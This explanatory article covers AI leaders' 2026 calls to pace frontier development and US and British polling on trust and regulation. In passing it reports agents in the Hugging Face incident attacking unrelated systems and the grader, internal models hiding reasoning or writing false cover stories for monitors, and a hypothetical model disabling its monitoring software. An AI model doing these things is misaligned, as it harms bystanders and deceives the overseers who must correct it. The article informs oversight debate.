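# Public trust in tech leaders' AI safety warnings, and whether governments should oversee AI developers

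## What are AI company leaders warning about, and what do they ask for?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the AI industry to make its models more capable at a slower rate (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its main rivals are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed within hours. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) also names Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, among those who backed the essay's direction. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis was more guarded, saying that the details still needed work (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

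Eleven weeks later, the United States had no new AI law. The leaders were still building the technology on 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a memo, and Hassabis endorsed a global pact on human control of AI.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. A single model can write software, summarise a contract and help plan a laboratory experiment, so its makers cannot foresee everything people will do with it.

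The leaders warn about two kinds of danger, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that a person uses a model to do harm, for instance to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes, which can happen even if nobody intends harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for tracking severe risks, covers both. It lists biological, chemical and cyber capabilities because people could turn them into weapons or attacks, and self-improvement partly because it could make AI systems harder for humans to control.

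A company can limit misuse by choosing who gets a model and which requests the model will refuse. Those measures do little against loss of control, which could begin during training or testing. Rules that apply only at the point of sale would not cover this risk, because it could arise before any customer uses the model.

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing a growing share of the work of building the next, more capable AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for the end point, a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and the company's researchers wrote that they had not reached that point. Most of the current debate is about the period before it. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August. Several teams there had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because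 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) now handle much of that work. People still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The fear is that each better model will speed up the research that produces the next one, leaving people less and less time to check each model.

Most of these leaders now favour pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Much of that safety work is alignment, the effort to make a model's actions match what people intend. Jasmine Wang coined the term "pacing" while working on safety at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees made it popular. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a comparison in which pausing is like stepping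 on a car's brakes, while pacing is like not bolting a rocket engine to a car that is already doing 65 miles an hour.

### From 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk signed it, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not. In May Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the technology could go badly wrong, and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. Two weeks later Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Also in May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful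 systems and admitted that the company did not yet know how to let the public set the limits.

Similar statements followed. In November 2025, OpenAI said that the economic transition might be very difficult and that some systems already outperformed the smartest humans at certain intellectual tasks (Rediff, 2025). In January 2026, Amodei wrote a 38-page essay about an imminent "real danger" of damage to civilisation, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed. In July, 1,134 staff at AI companies, including OpenAI, made a joint appeal (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Six days before Amodei's September essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged "extreme caution" and said he expected the labs to slow down voluntarily (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, 2026).

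Amodei did not want a pause in 2023 but wants a slowdown now. He writes that the question in 2023 was what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so he thinks a year or two of extra time would now produce real knowledge.

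In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why he changed his mind about regulation. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so early rules could easily have created paperwork and missed the danger. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only made developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. Anthropic then developed Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company declined to release it to the public. By June, Amodei wanted binding rules like those for aviation. They would require outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three risks, and would let the government block a model that failed.

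The bacteria argument is a decent reason to think alignment researchers would have gained little from a pause in 2023, but it applies less well to everyone else. Amodei complains in the June essay that Congress can take several years to act, and in September he listed time for public deliberation as one of the benefits of pacing. Legislators could have used the extra time even if researchers could not, though Amodei would probably reply that they would have written the wrong rules.

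Two developments moved him from calling for testing to calling for a slowdown. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, he writes, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was an incident named after OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. A large group of AI agents, without being asked to, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. They also tried to break into the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

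Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that agents can act against their makers' wishes outside a laboratory exercise, and Amodei says that milder cases have occurred at other companies, including Anthropic. His warning of catastrophe also relies on a forecast of how capable agents will become, though he gives a timeframe, the first half of which ends in March 2027.

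### Amodei's two essays

In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside the company with desks, badges, company laptops and access like an employee's. They would check the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei borrows the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes sit among a bank's own staff, and he committed Anthropic to it at once. OpenAI made the same commitment within days. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of that coordination is legally difficult for competitors, so governments would have to help. Third, the United States and its allies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, especially China, as far as each side could verify what the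 other was doing.

Embedded evaluators come first because the rest depends on them. Rivals have little reason to rely on a promise to go slowly if they can't check whether anyone is keeping it.

By 30 November the plan had become an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles, which would bind only companies at or near the frontier:

1. Risk assessment. A company would assess a new frontier model each time it began training the model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
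2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or private bodies holding a government licence, would test the models. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, through a defined administrative process.
3. Embedded evaluators. The September commitment would become a legal duty for every frontier company.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait before using a new model to help build its successor.
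5. Pacing the frontier. As a model's capabilities crossed set thresholds, the government could block its training or deployment unless safety and security had improved to match.

He wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm even when they have complied with the rules, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

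The fourth and newest principle would apply when a company finishes a model significantly more capable than its last one. For 60 to 90 days, its researchers could not use the new model to help make future models more capable, and would keep using the old one instead. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei compares the measure to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

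In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a mathematical model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months. The effect is small because research would continue with an AI model that is only slightly behind. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. The two sets of estimates are not independent, since both come from a mathematical model built by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, and Lifland stresses the wide uncertainty. Amodei's case for pacing rests on gaining "an extra year or two", which is much more than the initial waiting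 period would provide on these estimates. The rest would have to come from the fifth principle or a much longer wait.

Anthropic's first steps fall short of what it wants the law to require. It will wait 14 days, as an experiment, and has delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland's model estimates that dangerous capabilities would be delayed by a median of two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Both men may be right, because a six-week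 delay can hurt Anthropic considerably in the market but hardly delay dangerous capabilities if its research continues in the meantime, as it does.

Critics who share the fear consider these proposals timid. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared the September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading the second essay, he revised the lower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He wants development to stop, and Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Amodei still considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build the technology first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

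### OpenAI's memo and Hassabis's pact

Amodei writes mostly about the danger of building AI carelessly, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Altman and Brockman doubt that building it well is enough. Even with perfectly aligned AI, they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they therefore propose a limit on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

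Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions are, on average, as spread out as a choice among ten equally likely next words, and a lower score means better prediction. Every lab can calculate perplexity, but it does not show by itself how far a model exceeds people, so somebody would still have to decide which score goes with which limit. They say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

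As Constantin points out, they do not say where that threshold lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary that reuses the memo's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, read the memo as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, since a ceiling on capability is in principle stronger than a waiting period. But as a proposal for government, the memo is much less developed than Amodei's essay, which names the duties and would give the state power to enforce them. OpenAI has asked for public rules elsewhere. Gonzalez (2026), in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*, reported that in September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements, and Altman wanted a compact between Washington and Beijing.

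Hassabis made the smallest commitment on 30 November. He endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and said he looked forward to working with governments on the balance. He had earlier made a more substantial proposal for a standards body for frontier AI, probably funded by industry, that would test models in areas relevant to national security. His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate their own industry.

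### Executives who disagree

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed new regulation at a San Francisco conference on 15 September, shortly after Amodei had made his case there. "We don’t need any new laws. We don’t need new regulations," he said (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He argued that market forces are already enough, and that a company that lacks confidence in a product's safety should hold it back until it can release something customers will accept. Days later he told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, thought Huang's position had hardened, because weeks earlier he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control.

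Huang has been fairly consistent in wanting each company to decide for itself, moving as fast as it can and stopping by choice when something is wrong. He even thinks that labs unable to control their systems should shut down, as the title of TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems* (2026) indicates. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on the market. Customers punish a company for a bad product they have bought, but this does not protect bystanders such as the targets in the Hugging Face incident, which had no connection with the agents' task.

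Huang has money at stake too. *黄仁勋连番发声：不需要法规来控制AI发展*, 龙's report for a Chinese financial news site, lists a $30 billion Nvidia investment in OpenAI this year, a promise of up to $10 billion for Anthropic and a $2 billion stake in xAI. These labs are also major buyers of Nvidia's chips, and a slowdown could reduce those sales.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, also rejects a coordinated slowdown. He argues that every lab has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its models safely, and that "significant liability" holds it to this. Amodei replies that liability should stay but cannot ensure safety on its own. Cohere, a smaller AI developer, also objected to joint safety standards, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026). Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, welcomes deliberate pacing and embedded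 evaluators, but insists that a handful of entities must not control the effort and wants other countries and academia to take part.

### Three separate questions

People who argue about these statements often treat three questions as one: whether the warning is true, whether the speaker is sincere, and who should act.

Huang puts the risk at zero, while Amodei warns of a runaway swarm of AI agents. Only evidence about AI systems can settle which claim is right, such as what agents have done in real incidents and how much research they can do unaided. The speakers' finances can't settle it, because someone can profit from a true warning or be honestly mistaken.

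Financial interests matter when judging whether the warnings are sincere. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing only days before it raised the idea of a pause over self-improvement earlier in 2026, and Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, on companies jumping on a "hype train". *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose when it announced its delay on 30 November. The rise is consistent with either a calculated gesture or an honest decision that investors happened to like.

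People who accept the warning and believe it is sincere can still disagree about who should act. Musk has warned about AI for years, yet he doubts that an official without deep technical knowledge can judge whether a model is fit for release, and would give competitors a week or two to test it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, objects that Amodei's rules would favour the large companies that can afford to comply. Even if Sacks is right, the danger could be as large as Amodei believes.

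## Do people trust these leaders, and whom do they want in charge?

On 30 September 2026, eighteen days after Amodei's first essay, Quinnipiac University published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a national poll of American adults. It found that 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had little or none. Nearly half (45%) had none. The poll also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

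The people who distrust tech leaders are largely the same people who fear for human survival. If 74% of a sample distrust the leaders and 73% fear for human survival, at least 47% must do both, because the two shares add up to 147%. By the same arithmetic, at least 60% both distrust the leaders and want independent standards for their companies.

People can consistently distrust AI leaders and worry about AI, since someone who thinks the builders are reckless or greedy has an extra reason to worry about what they build. Distrust would remove that worry only for people who were worried solely because of the leaders' warnings, and many Americans seem to have other reasons. When Quinnipiac made them choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. The Hugging Face attack, which Amodei relied on in September, was an example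 of AI agents doing harm on their own, the less common concern.

### Do people think the warnings are sincere?

A person can distrust executives in general and still think they mean what they say about extinction. In a survey by the polling firm Public First for Politico, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Another 26% said the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Public First polled 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei's essay, and the margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

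About a quarter of people in the poll gave neither answer, and people can think that Altman believes his own warning without thinking that he is right or that he will act on it. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, therefore went too far in taking the poll to mean that the public is by and large "buying what AI leaders are saying".

If about half of adults call the warnings sincere and only 24% trust the leaders who give them, then at least roughly a quarter of Americans think the leaders are honest about the danger but still don't trust them. This estimate is rough because it combines two polls with different samples and wording.

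Some of this distrust may concern the leaders' reasons for building AI. CBS News (2026) and the pollster YouGov surveyed 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May 2026 (margin of error 2.7 points) and offered them a range of possible reasons why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Big majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine and to simplify everyday tasks. Since all four reasons drew majorities, a fair number of people must see both selfish and generous motives in the same companies.

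Trust in businesses generally is about as low. A survey by Bentley University and Gallup, reported by Semafor, found that only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Republicans remain the most trusting political group, but Gallup (2026) found that their trust had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any group.

In Britain, three in five people say they aren't fans of the big AI companies (Hale, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, 2026). But nearly six in ten agree with AI executive Dario Amodei's 2025 forecast that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within five years (King's College London, *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work*, 2026).

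These attitudes vary by country. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) compared Britain with 31 other countries and found Britons less confident about AI than people in many of them. In Britain, 37% trusted companies that use AI to protect their data, and 35% felt that AI had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, against an average of 54% across the 32 countries. The share of Britons who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. Ipsos measured attitudes to AI products and the businesses that use them, not whether people believe Altman or Amodei, but the differences between countries are still a good reason not to treat American and British opinion as world opinion.

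### How wording changes the answer

The share of Americans who fear that AI could end humanity is 73%, 63% or 27%, depending on the poll.

Quinnipiac got the highest figure, 73%, by asking how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"; 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Public First asked instead how large the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In its poll, 17% answered "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate, for a total of 63%, which news reports rounded to two-thirds. The lowest figure comes from the magazine The Argument, which surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 and found that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

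The same belief can count as a yes in two polls and a no in a third. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned, and might well tell Public First that the risk is moderate or significant. But they would tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely, because 10% is far below half.

The gap narrows if we count only the stronger answers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned, and in Public First's, 37% thought the risk was significant or almost certain. So between a quarter and two-fifths of Americans seriously fear extinction, and another quarter or more fear it less strongly.

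Wording probably explains most of the difference, but it may not explain all of it, because The Argument's poll was also earlier than the other two and included only registered voters. In December 2025, nine months before Amodei's essay, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity (29% very and 45% somewhat, which don't add up to 75% because of rounding). YouGov polled 1,287 UK adults for its general questions on AI. About three-quarters of people seem to say they are "concerned" when asked, with or without alarming news.

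Fear of this sort does not always make AI a political priority. Only 6% of voters surveyed by The Argument listed AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all those surveyed thought extinction likely but left AI off the list. Some of them may have chosen "likely" without fully believing it. Others may feel helpless, like the Minnesota truck driver quoted in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), who told the Associated Press, "I really don’t have anything I can do to control it."

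Support for a pause also depends on how many options a poll offers. Public First offered two, and 48% preferred pausing development because AI is already "good enough", while 31% preferred continuing for the sake of the benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also concluded that Americans want to slow development without stopping it. So a good part of the support for a pause comes from people who would settle for a slower pace if a pollster offered it, and most of the AI company leaders now ask for a slower pace too.

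Wording has so much influence partly because few people know the subject well. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* asked 5,154 American adults whether twelve statements about AI were accurate. On average, they got 48% right, about the same as chance. People who use AI every day got 49% right, although 82% of them said they understood the basics.

Polls commissioned by campaigners need to be read with more care. In September 2025 the Bullfinch Group surveyed 2,000 adults for the advocacy group Demand Progress, with a margin of error of 2.19 points. According to Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), the pollster asked whether people believed AI could soon "be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave developing biological or nuclear weapons and blackmailing users as examples. Only 63% said yes, which is a little surprising because the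 question included frightening examples and covered anything that could conceivably happen.

Other campaign polls agree with neutral ones. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), published in January by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI rules, reported that 55% of voters in closely fought Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks and 19% were more excited about its growth. The nonpartisan Pew Research Center found in June that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. *Trump and AI* (2026), a results sheet with no named sponsor, reported that 1,007 likely voters put safety ahead of innovation by 76% to 12% in mid-September (margin of error 4 points). A Democratic and a Republican firm polling jointly for Fox News had found a similar split in May, when 80% preferred rules that protect the public and 19% preferred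 rules that promote innovation.

### Did the warnings make people more worried?

Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, as Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported. In September 2026, after the leaders' warnings, it was 53%. The March poll reached 1,397 adults by phone with a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, so the two-point drop is too small to show a real change. All of the increase on this question came before September.

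Other surveys also found more negative views of AI before then. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. In a poll of 1,000 registered voters for NBC News, which ended on 3 March, 57% thought the risks outweighed the benefits and 34% thought the opposite. Only 26% had a favourable view of AI, and only Iran scored lower in the survey, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

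Concern jumped earlier in yearly surveys by Pew Research Center. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and has stayed within two points of 52% since. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the extinction statement in 2023, but millions of people also first tried ChatGPT that year, and yearly figures cannot separate the effects of the two.

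Some evidence suggests that concern about AI rose in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) drew on a poll of 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings about the technology. These reports are compatible with Quinnipiac's flat trend, because people can become more afraid of a catastrophe without changing their minds about AI in daily life.

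Comparing polls from different pollsters can make concern about AI appear to rise or fall, depending on which polls are chosen. In January 2026, 59% of voters told Fox News that AI was moving too fast. In May the figure was 71% in a survey by YouGov (2026) and The Economist. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a figure of 64% in late September, from a poll by the AP-NORC Center, which is run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Comparing September with January would suggest that the warnings raised concern by five points, while comparing it with May would suggest that they lowered it by seven.

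Differences in answer options also make the 2025 polls hard to compare. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found in August 2025 that 36% of Americans thought AI's drawbacks for society outweighed its benefits, below the 44% Quinnipiac found in April. But YouGov let people say that the benefits and drawbacks were about equal, and 20% did. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare because most surveys cover only a single point in time.

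Even a clear rise after 12 September would not prove that the warnings caused it. Newspapers covered the Hugging Face attack in the same week. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Candidates were arguing about data centres before the November elections, and fear for jobs had been growing for a year. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, up from 73% in 2025. Executives may also issue warnings because they see the public turning against them.

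The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked more than 1,300 adults the same core questions in February and March 2026 and again in June and July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A third round would give a proper comparison with the period before the essays. To show cause, though, researchers would have to run an experiment that randomly assigns who hears a warning and from whom.

### Confidence in the government

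Americans doubt the government at least as much as they doubt the companies. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026 and published in June, 67% had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop it responsibly. In a CBS News poll in May, two-thirds said that government policy probably or definitely would not make sure people use AI appropriately.

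Voters' confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly was already low before the current administration took office. Fox News found 39% of voters confident in 2023 and 36% in January 2026. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as growing disbelief, but three points is too small a change to support that. A Fox poll of about a thousand voters has a margin of error of about three points, so the difference between two such polls has a margin of a little over four (the square root of 3² + 3²). Confidence may have slipped or may not have changed.

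Politicians do no better. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow reports that 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI. Asked which party would do a better job, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. In an April poll of voters by Fox News (2026), 51% said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said the Republicans. Because almost everyone in the Fox poll picked a party, its results don't show the large group that would rather choose neither.

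Even so, support for rules is high. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters wanted new regulations, and most thought neither Trump's administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough.

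### Differences between the parties

Democrats worry more than Republicans, but the parties are much closer on whether AI needs strict rules.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (May 2026) | 77% | 68% | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast (September 2026) | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| AI risks are very serious (September 2026) | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
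| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (September 2026) | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | The Express Tribune |
| Pause development (September 2026) | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters | The Express Tribune |
| Regulate AI strictly (July–August 2026) | 62% | 57% | Rutgers |
| At least some trust in the US to regulate AI (March 2025) | 36% | 54% | The Next Web |

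The two "too fast" polls have nearly the same result for Democrats, but the Republican figure is 14 points lower in September than in May. Trump had opposed a slowdown, which could have changed his supporters' views. The change of pollster could also explain the difference.

The Rutgers survey is large, but its sampling is weaker than that of the Pew and AP-NORC polls. It used volunteers from online panels, with quotas to match the population, whereas Pew and AP-NORC recruit people at random. Its most striking result is that Republicans overtook Democrats in confidence that AI would act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share who were confident rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans and fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats, while overall confidence stayed at 46%.

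Joe Biden was president during the first Rutgers survey and Trump during the latest. The obvious explanation is that people feel better about AI when their own party is in power, which would also fit the Republican lead in trust in the last row of the table. Neither survey tests this. If it is true, a federal AI regulator could lose one party's confidence every time the presidency switches parties.

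Six in ten Democrats told Fox News in May that they favoured working with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act on its own. That is an obstacle to the third step of Amodei's September plan, an understanding with China.

### Why people want rules from a government they doubt

People can believe the government should regulate AI and still doubt that it will do so effectively.

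The *UK AI Compass*, a survey by the consultancy Diffusion.Au, found that 80% of people in the UK did not trust the government to manage AI and 85% wanted stronger government action, so at least 65% must have said both. YouGov collected the data from 2,911 adults in December 2025, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. The survey also found that 63.5% wanted to rein in the unchecked power of the American billionaires behind AI. Support ranged from 90% among Green voters to 47% among Conservatives, with Reform voters at 55%.

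Many Americans seem to doubt the government's willingness to regulate AI, which gives them a reason to demand that it do more. A science teacher in Utah told the Associated Press that there was "no handling of the issue" under Trump beyond letting companies do what they want. She has little confidence in the government because it has not regulated AI, and she would have more if it did. People who think officials lack the skill to regulate AI, by contrast, might sensibly conclude that rules would do little good.

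Support also falls when a question mentions a drawback or says who would be in charge. It is 91% for guardrails in general and 86% for independent standards that slow development. Rutgers offered a choice between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, and 59% chose strict. When Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May (margin of error 3 points), 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, but only 51% thought the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility. These polls differ in more than wording, so the exact differences between their results mean little. Still, Quinnipiac's 86% is for independent standards, and the question does not say that a government agency would write them. That result is strong evidence that people want someone outside the companies to check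 them, but much weaker evidence that they want the federal government to do it.

### Who should be in charge

In the same Fox poll, 54% wanted the tech industry to have a great deal of responsibility, 51% said the same of the federal government, and 39% said so of state governments. People could give more than one answer, and many evidently wanted companies and government to share the responsibility.

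Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should regulate AI. The tech industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments with 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11%. About one in ten wanted no regulation. The industry came first only because supporters of public oversight were split among the three public authorities, which together had 61%, more than twice the industry's share.

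Most people would probably accept the outside testing in Amodei's November proposal, whether public agencies or licensed private bodies did it. But the power to block a model would have to go to one particular authority, and in the Fox poll no public authority had support from much more than a quarter of voters.

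## Why does the public learn about AI risk from executives?

AI companies know far more about their unreleased models than anyone else does, and their executives decide most of what the public hears about those models. Economists call this gap in knowledge an information asymmetry. A used-car dealer also knows more than the buyer, but the buyer can take the car to a mechanic, while very few people can inspect a frontier model before its release.

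Some models never reach the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) describes an August 2026 risk report in which Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2". The model appeared more powerful than Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company did not plan to release it. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would act against people's intentions in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Outsiders can't rerun the tests behind the new rating.

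Specialists depend on the companies too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* covered a month when Anthropic was in a public dispute with the US government, yet it called the company's own report on recursive self-improvement arguably the most important development. Amodei's June essay also relied on Mythos Preview, which most of his readers could not try.

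### How a finding leaves a company

Suppose that during a test, a new model switches off the software that monitors it. The news has to pass through six stages before a newspaper reader hears about it, and people can delay, soften or drop it along the way.

1. Testing. Somebody has to run a test that could reveal the behaviour. If the company skips that test, or runs it late, there is nothing to report. The model can also spoil the result. Some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them, according to sources quoted by Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.
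2. Interpretation. Researchers decide whether they have seen dangerous behaviour or a fault in the test. They can honestly disagree, and the milder reading may win.
3. Escalation. A researcher tells a manager, who may tell a safety team and then the executives. Anyone on the way can dismiss the finding as minor, and a release date makes that more tempting.
4. Review. Executives, lawyers and security staff decide what to publish and when. Some delays protect the public, because details of an unrepaired software flaw would help attackers. Other delays mainly protect the company, and outsiders can rarely tell which kind they are looking at.
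5. Publication. The company chooses the form, such as a technical report or an essay by its chief executive, and the words. Pages of test results may shrink to a rating like "low".
6. News coverage. Journalists choose which findings to report and whom to ask about them.

Outsiders can check some findings much more easily than others. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts noted that the attack needs impractical amounts of computing power, but VandeHei and Allen reported that cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. Cryptographers can check a mathematical argument without access to the model that produced it, but researchers need access to a model to check a claim that it deceives its overseers.

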